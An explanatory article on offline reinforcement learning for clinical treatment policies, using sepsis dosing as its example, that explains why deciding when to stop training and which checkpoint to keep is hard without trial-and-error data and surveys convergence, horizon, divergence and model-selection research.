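# When to stop training reinforcement-learning treatment policies on retrospective clinical data

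## Learning treatment policies from past patients' records

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning for making sequences of decisions, where each choice affects the situation in which the next is made and the result may appear only at the end. Much of medicine involves such decisions. For example, a doctor in an intensive care unit adjusts drugs every few hours for days, and finds out whether the whole course of treatment worked when the patient recovers or dies. Reinforcement learning produces a *policy*, a rule that gives a treatment, or a probability for each treatment, for each state a patient can be in.

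In games and robotics, a program usually learns its policy by trial and error, often in a simulator. Trial and error with patients may be costly or even dangerous, as Tang and Wiens (2021) point out in *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Medical researchers therefore use *offline reinforcement learning*, which learns a policy from a fixed set of recorded decisions and outcomes.

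Training without trial and error also removes the usual way of knowing when to stop. Developers of a chess program can play each new version against the last and stop when the new version no longer wins. There is no comparable test for a treatment policy trained only on past records, and longer training can fit the policy more and more closely to chance patterns in those records.

### The sepsis example

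Sepsis is a severe infection that leads to life-threatening organ failure. Treatments include intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the vessels. How much of each to give, and when, remains uncertain. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) derived a dosing policy from MIMIC-III, an open database of intensive-care admissions to a Boston teaching hospital between 2001 and 2012. For each of 17,083 admissions with sepsis, they divided up to 72 hours of measurements from around the onset of the illness into at most eighteen four-hour steps.

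Later studies have largely kept this setup. *An Empirical Study of Representation Learning for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Killian, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) applied it to 19,418 patients from the same database. *medR* (2026) uses the same grid of doses for 7,501 patients from the successor database, MIMIC-IV. *MIMIC-Sepsis* (2025) provides a public benchmark so that research groups can use the same definition of the patient group.

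A *state* is a description of the patient at one step. Komorowski and colleagues grouped patients' data on 48 variables into 750 clusters and treated each cluster as one state. Killian and colleagues used neural networks to compress each patient's history into a short list of numbers. An *action* is the treatment given during one step, here the total volume of fluid and the highest dose of vasopressor over the four hours. Each has five levels (none and four bands of increasing dose), so there are 25 possible actions. For fluids, the lowest band is under 50 millilitres per four hours and the highest is over 530.

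A *reward* is a number that scores a step. In this example it is zero until the last step, when it is +1 if the patient survives and −1 if the patient dies. Gao (2025), in *Stable CDE Autoencoders with Acuity Regularization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, uses this reward. Komorowski and colleagues used +100 and −100, which multiplies every value by a hundred without changing the ranking of treatments. Some groups have rewarded improvement in an organ-failure score at intermediate steps. According to *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021), the survival reward is simpler and harder to get wrong, but it is sparse, with only one informative number per patient, which makes learning less efficient and estimates of a policy's value noisier.

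The *discount factor*, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. At the common setting of 0.99, the reward for survival at the end of an eighteen-step stay has 0.99^17, or about 0.84, of its full value at the first decision, so late deaths count nearly as much as early ones.

The *Q-value* of a treatment in a state is the expected sum of discounted future rewards after giving that treatment and following a stated policy from then on. If the reward is +1 for survival and −1 for death, a Q-value of 0.8 corresponds roughly, ignoring the discount, to a 90 per cent chance of survival, since 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

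The *behaviour policy* is the way the recorded clinicians chose treatments. It isn't written down, so researchers have to estimate it. In *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) used the average recorded action in each state. The behaviour policy determines how much evidence the data contain about each treatment. In the sepsis cohort described in *A Reinforcement Learning Model for Optimal Treatment Strategies in Intensive Care*, clinicians gave no vasopressor at about 85 per cent of the steps. The remaining 15 per cent or so are spread across the 20 of 25 dose combinations that include a vasopressor.

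### Fitted Q iteration

The Q-values of the best possible policy determine the policy itself, which gives the treatment with the highest Q-value in each state. *Tree-Based Batch Mode Reinforcement Learning* (Ernst, Geurts and Wehenkel, 2005) presents *fitted Q iteration*, an algorithm that approximates those Q-values by solving a sequence of ordinary regression problems.

1. Break every patient's record into transitions. A transition consists of a state *s*, the treatment *a* that the patient received, the reward *r*, and the next state *s′*.
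2. Start with a Q-function that equals zero for every state and treatment.
3. For each transition, compute a regression target from the reward and the current Q-function.
4. Fit a regression model (a set of decision trees, say, or a neural network) that predicts the target from the state and the treatment. This model is the new Q-function.
5. Go back to step 3 with the new Q-function, and repeat until some stopping condition holds.
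6. Read off the policy: in each state, the treatment with the highest Q-value.

The target for transition *i* in iteration *k* is

$$y_i = r_i + \gamma \max_{a'} \hat{Q}_{k-1}(s'_i, a')$$

The target is the reward that followed, plus the discounted value of the treatment that is best in the next state according to the previous iteration's estimate. If the record ends at that step, the target is the reward alone.

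In a toy example, patients are either in shock or stable, and doctors give either fluids or a vasopressor. The records contain twenty transitions, five for each combination of state and treatment, and γ is 0.9 to keep the arithmetic short. With so few states, the regression model can be a table with one cell per combination, and the best fit for each cell is the average of its targets.

| State and treatment | Result of the five recorded steps | Q after iteration 1 | Q after iteration 2 |
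|---|---|---|---|
| Shock, fluids | 3 survived, 2 died | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Shock, vasopressor | 4 became stable, 1 died | −0.20 | 0.376 |
| Stable, fluids | 4 survived, 1 went into shock | 0.80 | 0.836 |
| Stable, vasopressor | 1 survived, 3 stayed stable, 1 died | 0.00 | 0.432 |

In the first iteration the old Q-function is zero everywhere, so each target equals the reward. The average target for fluids in shock is (3 − 2)/5 = 0.20. For the vasopressor in shock it is −1/5 = −0.20, because the four patients who became stable have received no reward yet. A policy based on these values gives fluids in both states.

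In the second iteration, each transition into the stable state gets a target of 0 + 0.9 × 0.80 = 0.72, because the best treatment there has a value of 0.80. The vasopressor in shock now averages (4 × 0.72 − 1)/5 = 0.376, which is higher than the 0.20 for fluids, so the policy for shock switches to the vasopressor. In the stable state, fluids have four targets of 1 and one of 0.9 × 0.20 = 0.18, which average 0.836. The vasopressor has three targets of 0.72, one of 1 and one of −1, which average 0.432, so the policy there still chooses fluids.

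Stopping after one iteration would have produced a short-sighted policy. More generally, Ernst and colleagues describe the *k*-th iteration as approximating the best decision over the next *k* steps. In the sepsis example, an outcome eighteen steps away cannot influence the first decision until the eighteenth iteration.

But the switch to the vasopressor rests on five patients. If one more of them had died instead of becoming stable, the vasopressor's average would have been (3 × 0.72 − 2)/5 = 0.032, and fluids would have stayed ahead however many iterations were run, because every iteration uses the same twenty transitions. Stopping too early is therefore one source of error, and limited data is another. Real applications add a third, because a flexible regression model replaces the table and can fit new noise at each iteration.

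### Early stopping in supervised learning

Outside reinforcement learning, there is a routine way to decide when to stop training. For example, a neural network might be trained to predict from the first day's measurements whether a patient will die. This is *supervised learning*, because every example comes with the right answer, called its label. Before training, the researchers set some patients aside. The *training loss* is the average error on the patients the network learns from, and the *validation loss* is the average error on the patients set aside. At first both fall, as the network learns patterns that hold for patients in general. Later the training loss keeps falling while the validation loss begins to rise, because the network has started to memorise peculiarities of the training patients. This divergence is the usual sign of *overfitting*.

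Early stopping ends training near the point where the validation loss stops falling and starts to rise. Because the loss fluctuates, most rules include some *patience*, the number of consecutive checks without improvement after which training ends. Suppose the patience is three and the validation loss after successive passes through the data is 0.40, 0.35, 0.33, 0.34, 0.36, 0.35. Training ends after the sixth pass, and the researchers keep the *checkpoint*, or saved copy of the network, from the third.

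Parts of offline reinforcement learning can use this method unchanged. Tang and Wiens applied it within each iteration of fitted Q iteration, holding out 10 per cent of the data and stopping after 10 passes without improvement, or after 100 passes at most. The targets are fixed within an iteration, so the validation loss measures how well the network reproduces them. It can't show whether to run another iteration, because the targets would then change, which is why *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls them "moving targets".

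In Gao's study, one network learned to summarise each patient's history by predicting measurements in the records, and Gao decided when to stop training it using a set of conditions that included its validation loss. The treatment policy built on those summaries had no comparable label to learn from, and Gao trained it for a fixed 200,000 epochs.

### Why the rule does not carry over to policies

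A validation label can be used to check a predictive model because the label does not depend on what the model predicts. If a network predicts whether a patient in the held-out group died, the researcher can compare the prediction with what happened. A policy prescribes a treatment, so judging it requires knowing the patient's outcome under that treatment.

Consider a held-out patient in the toy case who was in shock, received fluids and survived. After one iteration, the policy also gives fluids, so the record provides evidence about that choice. After two iterations, the policy gives the vasopressor, and the record doesn't show whether the patient would have survived with that treatment. The better and the worse policy may differ on precisely the patients whose records lack the outcome needed to compare them.

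In the sepsis example, each patient received one of 25 dose combinations at each step, and the records don't show what the other 24 would have done. Over eighteen steps there are about 1.5 × 10²⁵ possible treatment sequences, and each patient went through only one. The average outcome of held-out patients measures how well their clinicians did, so it is the same for every checkpoint.

One might test a new policy by counting only the patients whose clinicians happened to do what it prescribes. Komorowski and colleagues looked at this agreement in a second database, where the fluid dose was close to the suggested one about 36 per cent of the time and the vasopressor dose about 58 per cent. Patients who received doses similar to the suggested ones had the lowest mortality. But testing a policy over a whole stay requires agreement at every step, which leaves few patients, and those who remain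 may have been less ill to begin with (confounding).

Researchers can also compute the algorithm's own loss, the *temporal-difference error*, on held-out patients. This is the gap between a Q-value and the reward plus the estimated value of the next state. Unlike an ordinary validation loss, it uses a target that depends on the Q-function under test, so a small error shows mainly that the Q-values agree with one another from step to step. For example, a Q-function that equals 0.8 for every state and every treatment cannot rank treatments, but its error is small. With γ at 0.99, the error is 0.008 at every step before the last, because the reward at those steps is zero. At the last step, the Q-function is still roughly right on average in a group with about 9 per cent mortality.

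Researchers instead use *off-policy evaluation*, which uses data recorded under one policy to estimate how a new policy would perform. This estimate can stand in for a validation score, but it depends on assumptions and is subject to error, whereas supervised learning can compare predictions with observed answers. In 2025, Lee and colleagues still found no standard pipeline for offline reinforcement learning comparable to the training and validation routine of supervised learning.

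### Three separate decisions

In supervised learning, researchers use the validation loss to decide when to end training and which checkpoint to keep, and to get at least a first idea of whether the model is any good. Without a validation loss, these become separate decisions that need separate evidence, though studies often treat them as a single decision called "stopping".

When to stop training depends on the algorithm and the computing budget. Komorowski and colleagues used policy iteration, a relative of fitted Q iteration that works on a table of estimated transition probabilities, and ran it until the policy converged. Killian and colleagues decided in advance to run 200,000 iterations. Training for too long need not do harm if the researchers have saved checkpoints, since they can go back to an earlier one.

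Choosing which checkpoint to keep means comparing candidates. Tang and Wiens treat the number of iterations as a setting, like the size of the network. They trained candidates for 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 iterations and ranked them all by off-policy evaluation. Komorowski and colleagues chose among finished policies in a similar way. They built 500 models from different groupings of the training data and kept the one with the highest lower confidence bound on its estimated value in the fifth of the patients they had set aside. Convergence alone is not enough to make this choice. On benchmark control problems, Ernst and colleagues found that a regression method that did not guarantee convergence of the Q-functions gave consistently better results than one that did.

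Ranking checkpoints does not show whether any of them should be used on patients, because even a set of harmful policies has a best member. That requires comparing the chosen policy with what clinicians already do, on patients who were not used to choose it. Killian and colleagues scored their policies on the test patients every 500 iterations, which gives 400 scores per run. Anyone who picked the checkpoint with the highest score would be using the same patients to choose it and to evaluate it. Komorowski and colleagues evaluated their chosen policy on a second database of 79,073 admissions, where they estimated its median value at 84.5, against 56.9 for the clinicians, on a scale from −100 to 100. They still wrote that the policy needed prospective evaluation in clinical trials.

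A policy can also recommend treatment in some patient states and leave the decision to clinicians in others. Lee and colleagues trained a policy for when to give diuretics, drugs that remove excess fluid, on hospital stays from 2015 to 2018, and kept the 2019 stays for the final test. Their policy left the decision to clinicians in the 36 of its 60 states where the choice of treatment appeared to make little difference to the outcome.

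## Convergence and what it guarantees

Fitted Q iteration converges when patients fall into a finite number of states and the Q-values are stored in a table, as in the toy example of shock and stable patients. The usual rules for ending training, such as stopping once the values or recommendations no longer change, come from this case.

### Exact convergence in a table

If two tables of Q-values differ by at most *d* in any cell, running one iteration on both with the same records produces tables that differ by at most γ*d*. The rewards are identical, so they cancel. Neither picking the best treatment in the next state nor averaging over patients can widen the largest gap, and the discount then multiplies the gap by γ. Mathematicians call such an operation a *contraction*.

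The results of two successive iterations are also a pair of tables. If the last iteration moved no value by more than *d*, the next will move none by more than γ*d*, the one after that by no more than γ²*d*, and so on. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, use the same shrinking series in a proof. Adding up all the changes still to come gives a bound on the remaining error:

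$$\max_{s,a}\left|Q_\infty(s,a)-Q_k(s,a)\right| \;\le\; \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\;\max_{s,a}\left|Q_k(s,a)-Q_{k-1}(s,a)\right|$$

Here *Q*∞ is the limit and *Q*k is the table after *k* iterations. With γ at 0.99, the factor γ/(1 − γ) is 99. If a program stops when no value has moved by more than 0.01 in an iteration, a value may still be 0.99 away from its limit, on a scale from −1 to 1. This would happen if the value then rose by 0.0099, 0.0098, and so on for hundreds of iterations. To guarantee an error below 0.01, the program would have to wait until the last change was about 0.0001 or less.

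The bound covers the worst case, and the actual error is often much smaller. In the toy example, where γ is 0.9 and the factor is 9, the third iteration changes the values by at most 0.032. The bound on the remaining error is therefore 0.29, but the actual error is 0.030.

*Policy iteration*, the algorithm behind the sepsis policy of Komorowski and colleagues, has a simpler stopping rule that requires no choice of tolerance. The algorithm computes the exact values of the current policy, switches each state to the treatment that looks best under those values, and repeats until no recommendation changes. The final policy is exactly optimal for the table. In the toy example, a policy that gives fluids to everyone is worth 0.20 in shock, and switching to the vasopressor there would be worth 0.402. The algorithm makes the switch, recomputes the values, and stops because no other switch would improve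 the policy.

The same rule is unsafe in fitted Q iteration, whose intermediate values don't belong to any finished policy. If a sepsis patient's record has five steps left, every treatment in the patient's current state has a value of zero for the first four iterations, because no outcome has reached that state yet. The recommendation stays the same throughout, but it is arbitrary and may change at the fifth iteration.

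### Optimal for the records

The limit is the best solution to the *empirical decision process*, a decision problem in which each treatment leads to each next state exactly as often as it did in the records. If four of five recorded patients in shock became stable on the vasopressor, the chance of that happening in the empirical decision process is 80 per cent, whatever it is for patients in general.

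Suppose the real chance of becoming stable on the vasopressor is 60 per cent, with death in the other 40 per cent, and the other recorded frequencies are right. Fluids are then the better treatment for shock, with a real value of 0.20 against about 0.04 for the vasopressor. The converged policy still recommends the vasopressor and values it at 0.43. Such a mistake is not unusual, because with a real chance of 60 per cent, four or more of five patients become stable about one time in three. More iterations don't correct the mistake, since they only bring the value in the table closer to 0.43.

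Convergence therefore removes the error that comes from stopping too early, but not the error that comes from limited data.

### Iterations as a planning horizon

*K* iterations account for rewards only up to *K* steps ahead, so limiting the number of iterations also limits how much of the patient's later course can affect a decision. In the sepsis example, 18 iterations cover the full 72 hours. Six iterations cover only 24 hours, so a death recorded at hour 30 has no influence on the first decision.

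The number of iterations is a medical choice as well as a computational one, because stopping early produces a short-sighted policy. Jiang and colleagues found that a short-sighted policy can be the better one when researchers have estimated the decision process from limited data.

They varied the discount factor γ, which sets a planning horizon of roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, or 100 steps at 0.99 and 10 at 0.9. They generated 1,000 random decision problems with ten states and two actions, and drew data sets of 5 to 50 ten-step sequences from each. They estimated the decision process from each data set, solved it exactly with several discount factors, and measured the resulting policies in the real problem, always with a discount factor of 0.99. As the planning horizon lengthened, the loss in the real problem fell and then rose, even though performance in the estimated process kept improving.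 The best horizon grew with the amount of data, but on average it stayed well short of the 100 steps used for evaluation.

The rise in loss is overfitting in the same sense as in supervised learning, and it appears here with no neural network and no unfinished optimisation. Jiang and colleagues explain it by counting policies. Fix the rewards and let the transition probabilities vary. With γ at zero, only one policy can be optimal, namely the one that takes the highest immediate reward. As γ approaches 1, almost every policy is optimal for some set of transition probabilities, so chance patterns in the data have far more policies to choose among. Their bound on the loss, for non-negative rewards of at most *R*max, has two parts:

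$$\text{loss} \;\le\; \frac{\gamma_{\text{true}}-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_{\text{true}})(1-\gamma)}\,R_{\max} \;+\; \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2\,|S|\,|A|\,|\Pi_\gamma|}{\delta}}$$

The first part of the bound is the loss from short-sightedness, and it vanishes when the planning discount γ equals the true one. The second is the loss from limited data. It shrinks as *n*, the number of observations of each treatment in each state, increases, and it grows with |Πγ|, the number of policies that could be optimal. |*S*| and |*A*| are the numbers of states and treatments, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. The multiplier 1/(1 − γ)² is 10,000 at a discount of 0.99 and 100 at 0.9.

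A further experiment limited how many steps ahead a search algorithm looked, which is closer to limiting the iterations. An intermediate depth again did best, and the best depth increased as the algorithm sampled more sequences.

Unlike the sepsis problem, the random problems in these experiments had a different reward for every state and action, so even a one-step policy had some basis for choosing an action. With a survival reward, every treatment earns zero until the last step, so a very short horizon gives no basis for choosing between treatments. Lowering γ to 0.9 has a similar but weaker effect. At the first decision of an eighteen-step stay, the reward for survival is discounted to 0.17 of its full value. The actions in the random problems were also chosen at random, whereas doctors do not choose treatments at random.

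Later work ties the benefit of a shorter horizon to the data. According to *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the benefit depends on how uniform the data are and on the mixing rate, which is how quickly the effect of the starting state fades. Simulations in *Comparison and Unification of Three Regularization Methods in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) suggest that the choice between a shorter horizon and other protections against overfitting should depend on how the data were collected. Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, report that a shorter horizon may help most when the state omits relevant information, as it usually does in clinical records.

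Jiang and colleagues also tried to pick the horizon from the data. They solved a process estimated from two thirds of the observations, then scored the resulting policy in a process estimated from the remaining third. This came close to the best fixed horizon at every sample size. They warn that a small validation set biases the score, because a process estimated from few observations looks less random than the real one.

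### Divergence in neural networks

The contraction argument requires that each cell of the table can be updated without changing the others. A neural network shares its weights among all states and treatments, so correcting one Q-value changes others, and no general theorem guarantees that the values converge.

Q-values sometimes grow without limit. The usual explanation is that the network overestimates treatments absent from the data and then learns from its own overestimates. Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*, describe the mechanism inside the network, which they call *self-excitation*. Suppose an update raises the Q-value of a recorded treatment by 0.10 to bring it closer to its target. Because of the shared weights, the update also raises the value of the best treatment in the next state, say by 0.12. The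 target then rises by 0.99 × 0.12, or about 0.119. This widens the gap, so the next update is larger and the cycle repeats.

Yue and colleagues turned this into a number they can compute during training, the largest eigenvalue of a matrix. The matrix compares how strongly an update moves the targets with how strongly it moves the predictions. If the eigenvalue is positive, the value estimates diverge. In a test with a two-layer network, they used training steps 450 to 500 to predict that the network would collapse at step 605, and it did. A higher discount factor made divergence more likely, which is another drawback of a long horizon. Layer normalisation, a standard component that rescales the signals inside a network, prevented divergence even when they kept only 1 per cent of the data.

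Their data came from simulated robots, and their theory left out some of the safeguards that practical algorithms include. In the sepsis example, divergence is at least easy to notice. If the only reward is +1 or −1 at the end, every true Q-value lies between −1 and +1, so a network that outputs 3 has gone wrong. Checking the range won't catch errors within it, such as an output of 0.8 that may also be wrong.

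### Loss of capacity in long training

A Q-network can also fail while its Q-values stay within bounds. Its last hidden layer turns each state and treatment into a list of numbers, called features, and the Q-value is a weighted sum of them. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured a network's *effective rank*, which is how many independent features it uses. On Atari video games, networks with 512 features often ended up using only 20 to 100. More gradient updates lowered the rank further, and performance usually fell with it.

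They traced the fall in rank to the moving targets, which include the network's own estimated values. The rank still fell when they restarted the network from scratch at every iteration, and when they used four times as much data. It did not fall when they trained the network to predict only the rewards that had actually followed. The result suggested why long training does harm, and that a falling rank could serve as a warning sign that requires no new data.

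Rank has held up less well as a warning sign. In *An empirical study of implicit regularization in deep offline RL* (Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2022), the link between rank and performance appeared with one algorithm and a narrow range of settings, and disappeared when the range widened. Rank first dropped while networks learned simple behaviour, then rose as they learned more complex behaviour, and in some runs finally collapsed. A rule that stopped training at the first drop would keep a policy that had learned only simple behaviour. In some networks the rank never collapsed, depending on the activation function.

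Gulcehre and colleagues also used the rank to choose among networks trained at different learning rates. The rank worked fairly well after 2 million updates, but after 20 million, the number of units that had stopped responding to any input worked better. Since nobody can tell in advance which measure suits a new task, they consider both unreliable for selecting policies in general. Loss of capacity remains a risk of long training, especially in networks of the type Kumar and colleagues studied, but a falling rank is not enough to show that a policy has got worse.

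### Training past the best policy

In *NFQ2.0*, Lange, Hafner and Riedmiller (2025) revisited an early neural version of fitted Q iteration, using a physical cart that runs along a rail and has to swing up a pole and balance it. They let the program learn by trial and error for 134 attempts. Then they trained three new networks on the recorded data alone and tested each policy on the machine every four iterations.

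All three networks produced good policies after about 64 to 80 iterations. This agrees well with the rule that each iteration carries information back by one step, since the best recorded attempts took 45 to 70 steps to get the pole upright. The policies then stayed good for a while, but two of the three runs got visibly worse within the first 100 checks (400 iterations), even though Lange and colleagues had cut the learning rate to a tenth to delay this decline.

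The training loss was not a useful warning sign, because it became small early on and then fluctuated as the targets shifted. The minimum, mean and maximum Q-values were somewhat more informative, because they spread apart once information about success had propagated back through the recorded attempts. They helped identify the first policies worth testing, but someone still had to run those policies on the machine. Lange and colleagues conclude that learning from recorded data works well if the data include successful attempts, and that the main problem is knowing when to stop.

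Three runs on one machine are little evidence of how often this happens, and Lange and colleagues do not establish the cause. A cart and pole is also far simpler than a patient. Still, the experiment is a useful warning for medicine, because the networks learned a good policy and then lost it with further training on the same data. Nobody could have identified the iteration at which that happened without checking the policies on the machine.

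Users who must stop training without being able to test the policy can at least estimate how bad an unlucky stop would be. Swazinna, Udluft and colleagues (2022) designed their evaluation in *Comparing Model-free and Model-based Algorithms for Offline Reinforcement Learning* to measure this. They trained each algorithm five times on simulated industrial control data and regularly tested the current policy in the simulator. They then pooled the scores from the last 10 per cent of checkpoints in each run and reported the tenth percentile, which nine out of ten of these checkpoints exceed.

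The average and the tenth percentile of late checkpoints' scores can rank two algorithms differently. For example, 100 late checkpoints from one algorithm might include 85 policies that score 0.80 and 15 that score 0.20, for an average of 0.71, while all 100 from another score 0.70. The first algorithm has the higher average, but its tenth percentile is 0.20, compared with 0.70 for the second. A hospital that can deploy only one policy, and can't tell the good checkpoints from the bad, would have reason to prefer the second algorithm.

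Scores of this kind can vary sharply between similar data sets. One of the two strongest algorithms in the comparison scored −68.9, −243 and −62.9 (higher is better) on three data sets that differed only in the share of recorded actions that were random (40, 60 and 80 per cent). The method requires a simulator that gives the true score of every checkpoint, so it can't identify the good checkpoints in a run on patient records. It can still help researchers choose an algorithm that tolerates a badly timed stop.

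### Why a small TD error does not mean accurate values

A low training loss is a poor reason to stop training, although the loss is the one number that every run produces. Several groups, including Tang and Wiens, found that temporal-difference error is a poor guide to the quality of a policy. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) later showed why it is a poor guide even to the accuracy of the Q-values.

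They work with the *Bellman error*, which is the TD error averaged over everything that could happen next. Let Δ be the value error, the difference between an estimated Q-value and the true value under a fixed policy. The Bellman error ε is then

$$\varepsilon(s,a) = \Delta(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(s',a')\right]$$

The Bellman error is the value error at the current step minus the discounted average value error at the next step, so errors in the same direction mostly cancel. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, if every Q-value is too high by 1, the Bellman error is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. If the Q-values are too high or too low by 1 at random, the average size of the Bellman error is about 1. The second set of Q-values has about a hundred times the Bellman error of the first, although both are equally inaccurate. An average Bellman error of 0.01 is compatible with an average value error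 anywhere between about 0.005 and 1.

In a patient's record, the final outcome limits this cancellation, because the target for the last step includes no estimated next value. That limit can fail when the policy chooses a treatment that no recorded patient in the same state received. Suppose the records contain patients in shock who received the vasopressor and became stable, and the policy would then give them a drug that no stable patient in the records received. The network assigns that drug a value of 1.0 and, with γ at 0.9, assigns the vasopressor 0.9. The TD error for the vasopressor is 0.9 − 0.9 × 1.0 = 0. If the drug's true value is zero, both Q-values are badly wrong, but no recorded outcome contradicts them. Any other value for the drug would also give a TD error of zero, as long as the vasopressor's value was 0.9 times as large.

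Fujimoto and colleagues tested whether this happens outside constructed examples. On five simulated robot tasks, they compared a method that directly minimises the TD error with fitted Q evaluation, which computes the values of one fixed policy by repeated regression. In the noisiest data for a humanoid robot, the direct method ended with a mean squared Bellman error of 0.07, and its values were off by 63 per cent of the average true value. Fitted Q evaluation had a Bellman error of 484, but its values were off by 10 per cent. It was more accurate than the direct method on every data set recorded under a policy other than the one being evaluated. The tasks contained no randomness, so noise in the outcomes can't explain the result.

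In one finding more favourable to the TD error, the Bellman error closely tracked the value error among Q-functions from a single algorithm when the data came from the policy being evaluated. Checkpoints of one training run also come from a single algorithm, but patient records come from the clinicians' policy rather than the one being evaluated, so this finding does not apply.

### Can a better estimate rescue it?

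A year later, Zitovsky, de Marchi and colleagues (2023) partly defended the Bellman error in *Revisiting Bellman Errors for Offline Model Selection*. They argued that earlier studies had mostly tested the raw TD error, which mixes the Bellman error with chance. In the toy example, three of the patients given fluids for shock survived and two died, so the correct average for the records is 0.20. Because each outcome was +1 or −1, the mean squared TD error of this correct value is still 0.96. On average, the squared TD error equals the squared Bellman error plus the variance of the target. That variance differs between candidates because the target includes the candidate's own estimate of the next state's value. A Q-function can therefore score well just by giving every next state a similar value.

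Their method, Supervised Bellman Validation, removes the noise with a second regression:

1. Split the patients into a training set and a validation set, and train the candidate Q-functions on the training set.
2. For each candidate, compute the targets in the training set and fit a new regression model that predicts their average from the state and the treatment.
3. On the validation set, measure the gap between the candidate's Q-values and the predictions of the new model.
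4. Keep the candidate with the smallest mean squared gap.

A few months earlier, *Oracle Inequalities for Model Selection in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) had objected that estimating Bellman errors in this way creates a second selection problem, because it requires choosing an extra regression model. Zitovsky and colleagues answer that this is ordinary supervised model selection. Because the candidate is fixed, its targets are fixed too, and validation loss can be used to choose the regression model that predicts them best.

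In a simulated mobile-health problem with only 30 sequences of 25 steps and much randomness, the raw TD error selected poor policies and the new method selected good ones. Zitovsky and colleagues also used the new method to decide when to stop training on four Atari games. In all twelve data sets, stopping at the point it chose was at least as good as training to the end, but stopping by the raw TD error was not always as good. The computation took almost a week per Atari data set on six high-end processors, but under ten minutes on the smaller problems, which are closer in size to a clinical study.

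The method also requires at least one candidate to have a small Bellman error, a requirement that clinical data may not meet. In a four-state test problem, Zitovsky and colleagues looked only at candidates with large errors. The candidate with the smallest error in that group earned a return of 0.185, while another earned 0.953.

The data must also cover every treatment in every state. The guarantee limits the loss from using the chosen policy to 2/(ψ(1 − γ)²) times the Bellman error plus the error in estimating it, where ψ is the share of the data in the rarest combination of state and treatment. Komorowski and colleagues used 750 states and 25 treatments, which gives 18,750 combinations. Even if all of these were equally common in the data, the multiplier at a discount of 0.99 would be 375 million. This is a worst-case figure, and the method can perform far better. But if a treatment never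 occurs in some state, ψ is zero and the guarantee places no limit on the loss.

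## Kinds of overfitting to retrospective data

Researchers use "overfitting" for at least four reasons a treatment policy can score better on retrospective data than it would perform on patients. The policy may favour a treatment that a few patients happened to do well on (*sampling noise*). It may favour a treatment that nobody in the same state received, because the model overestimated its value (*extrapolation error*). It may be the checkpoint whose score the evaluation method happened to overestimate most. Or it may have learned a bias present throughout the records. Stopping training earlier reduces only some of these errors.

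### Rare treatments that look good by luck

Suppose doctors gave thousands of similar patients a common treatment, and 85 per cent survived. They also tried five rare treatments on four patients each. The rare treatments are all slightly worse, each with a true survival rate of 80 per cent.

The chance that all four patients on a given rare treatment survive is 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent. The chance that this happens with at least one of the five is

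$$1-\left(1-0.8^4\right)^5 \approx 0.93$$

With the usual reward of +1 for survival and −1 for death, a rare treatment whose four recipients all survived has an estimated Q-value of 1.0, although its true value is 0.6. The common treatment has a value of 0.70, so a policy that picks the highest Q-value will choose a rare treatment in about 93 per cent of such data sets. When it does, estimated survival is 100 per cent, but actual survival in this group falls from 85 to 80 per cent.

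Each of the five estimates is right on average, but the largest is usually too high by chance, so taking it introduces error. This can easily happen with the sepsis data because doctors seldom used most of the 25 dose combinations.

More data reduces the problem slowly. With 40 patients on each rare treatment, the chance that at least one of these treatments appears to beat 85 per cent is still about 59 per cent. With 400 patients on each, the chance is about 2 per cent.

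Testing on held-out patients can reveal the error, because there is only a 41 per cent chance that another four patients on the same treatment would all survive. But if researchers hold out a fifth of the patients, they can expect about one held-out patient on a rare treatment for every four in the training data, which is too few to identify the error.

In a table of Q-values, this error stops growing once the values converge. A neural network tends to fit the outcomes of the four patients only late in training, so stopping early can help, as in supervised learning.

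### Treatments missing from the records

*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) introduced the term extrapolation error and listed three sources of it. The records may lack a treatment, they may contain too few of its possible results, or the training loss may give most weight to treatments that the new policy seldom uses. The second source overlaps with sampling noise, so the term is most useful for treatments with no or almost no records in a given state.

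Even a table must hold a value for a treatment that was never recorded in a given state. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that Q-learning on fixed records treats an unrecorded combination of state and treatment as if it ended the episode with a reward equal to its starting value. If the table starts at zero, the unrecorded treatment keeps a value of zero, equivalent to a 50 per cent chance of survival. In a state where only 40 per cent of patients survived on every recorded treatment, those treatments are worth −0.2, so the policy prescribes a treatment that no recorded patient in that state received.

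When the data don't show how a treatment worked in a given state, a neural network estimates its value from similar states and treatments, and the estimate may be too high or too low. Picking the treatment with the highest estimate favors overestimates. These errors go uncorrected in offline training because the program can't try the overrated treatment and revise its estimate, as a program that learns by trial and error soon would.

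Fitted Q iteration also copies the inflated value into its own targets. Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, call the result *bootstrapping error*. If ζ is the total error in a Q-value after iteration *k*, and δ is the error newly made in that iteration, then

$$\zeta_k(s,a) \;\le\; \delta_k(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}\left[\zeta_{k-1}(s',a')\right]$$

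If each iteration adds an error of 0.02, equivalent to one percentage point of survival, the errors over an eighteen-step stay with γ at 0.99 can add up to 0.33 at the first decision, or about 17 percentage points. Some errors may be negative, but taking the maximum over actions tends to select overestimates.

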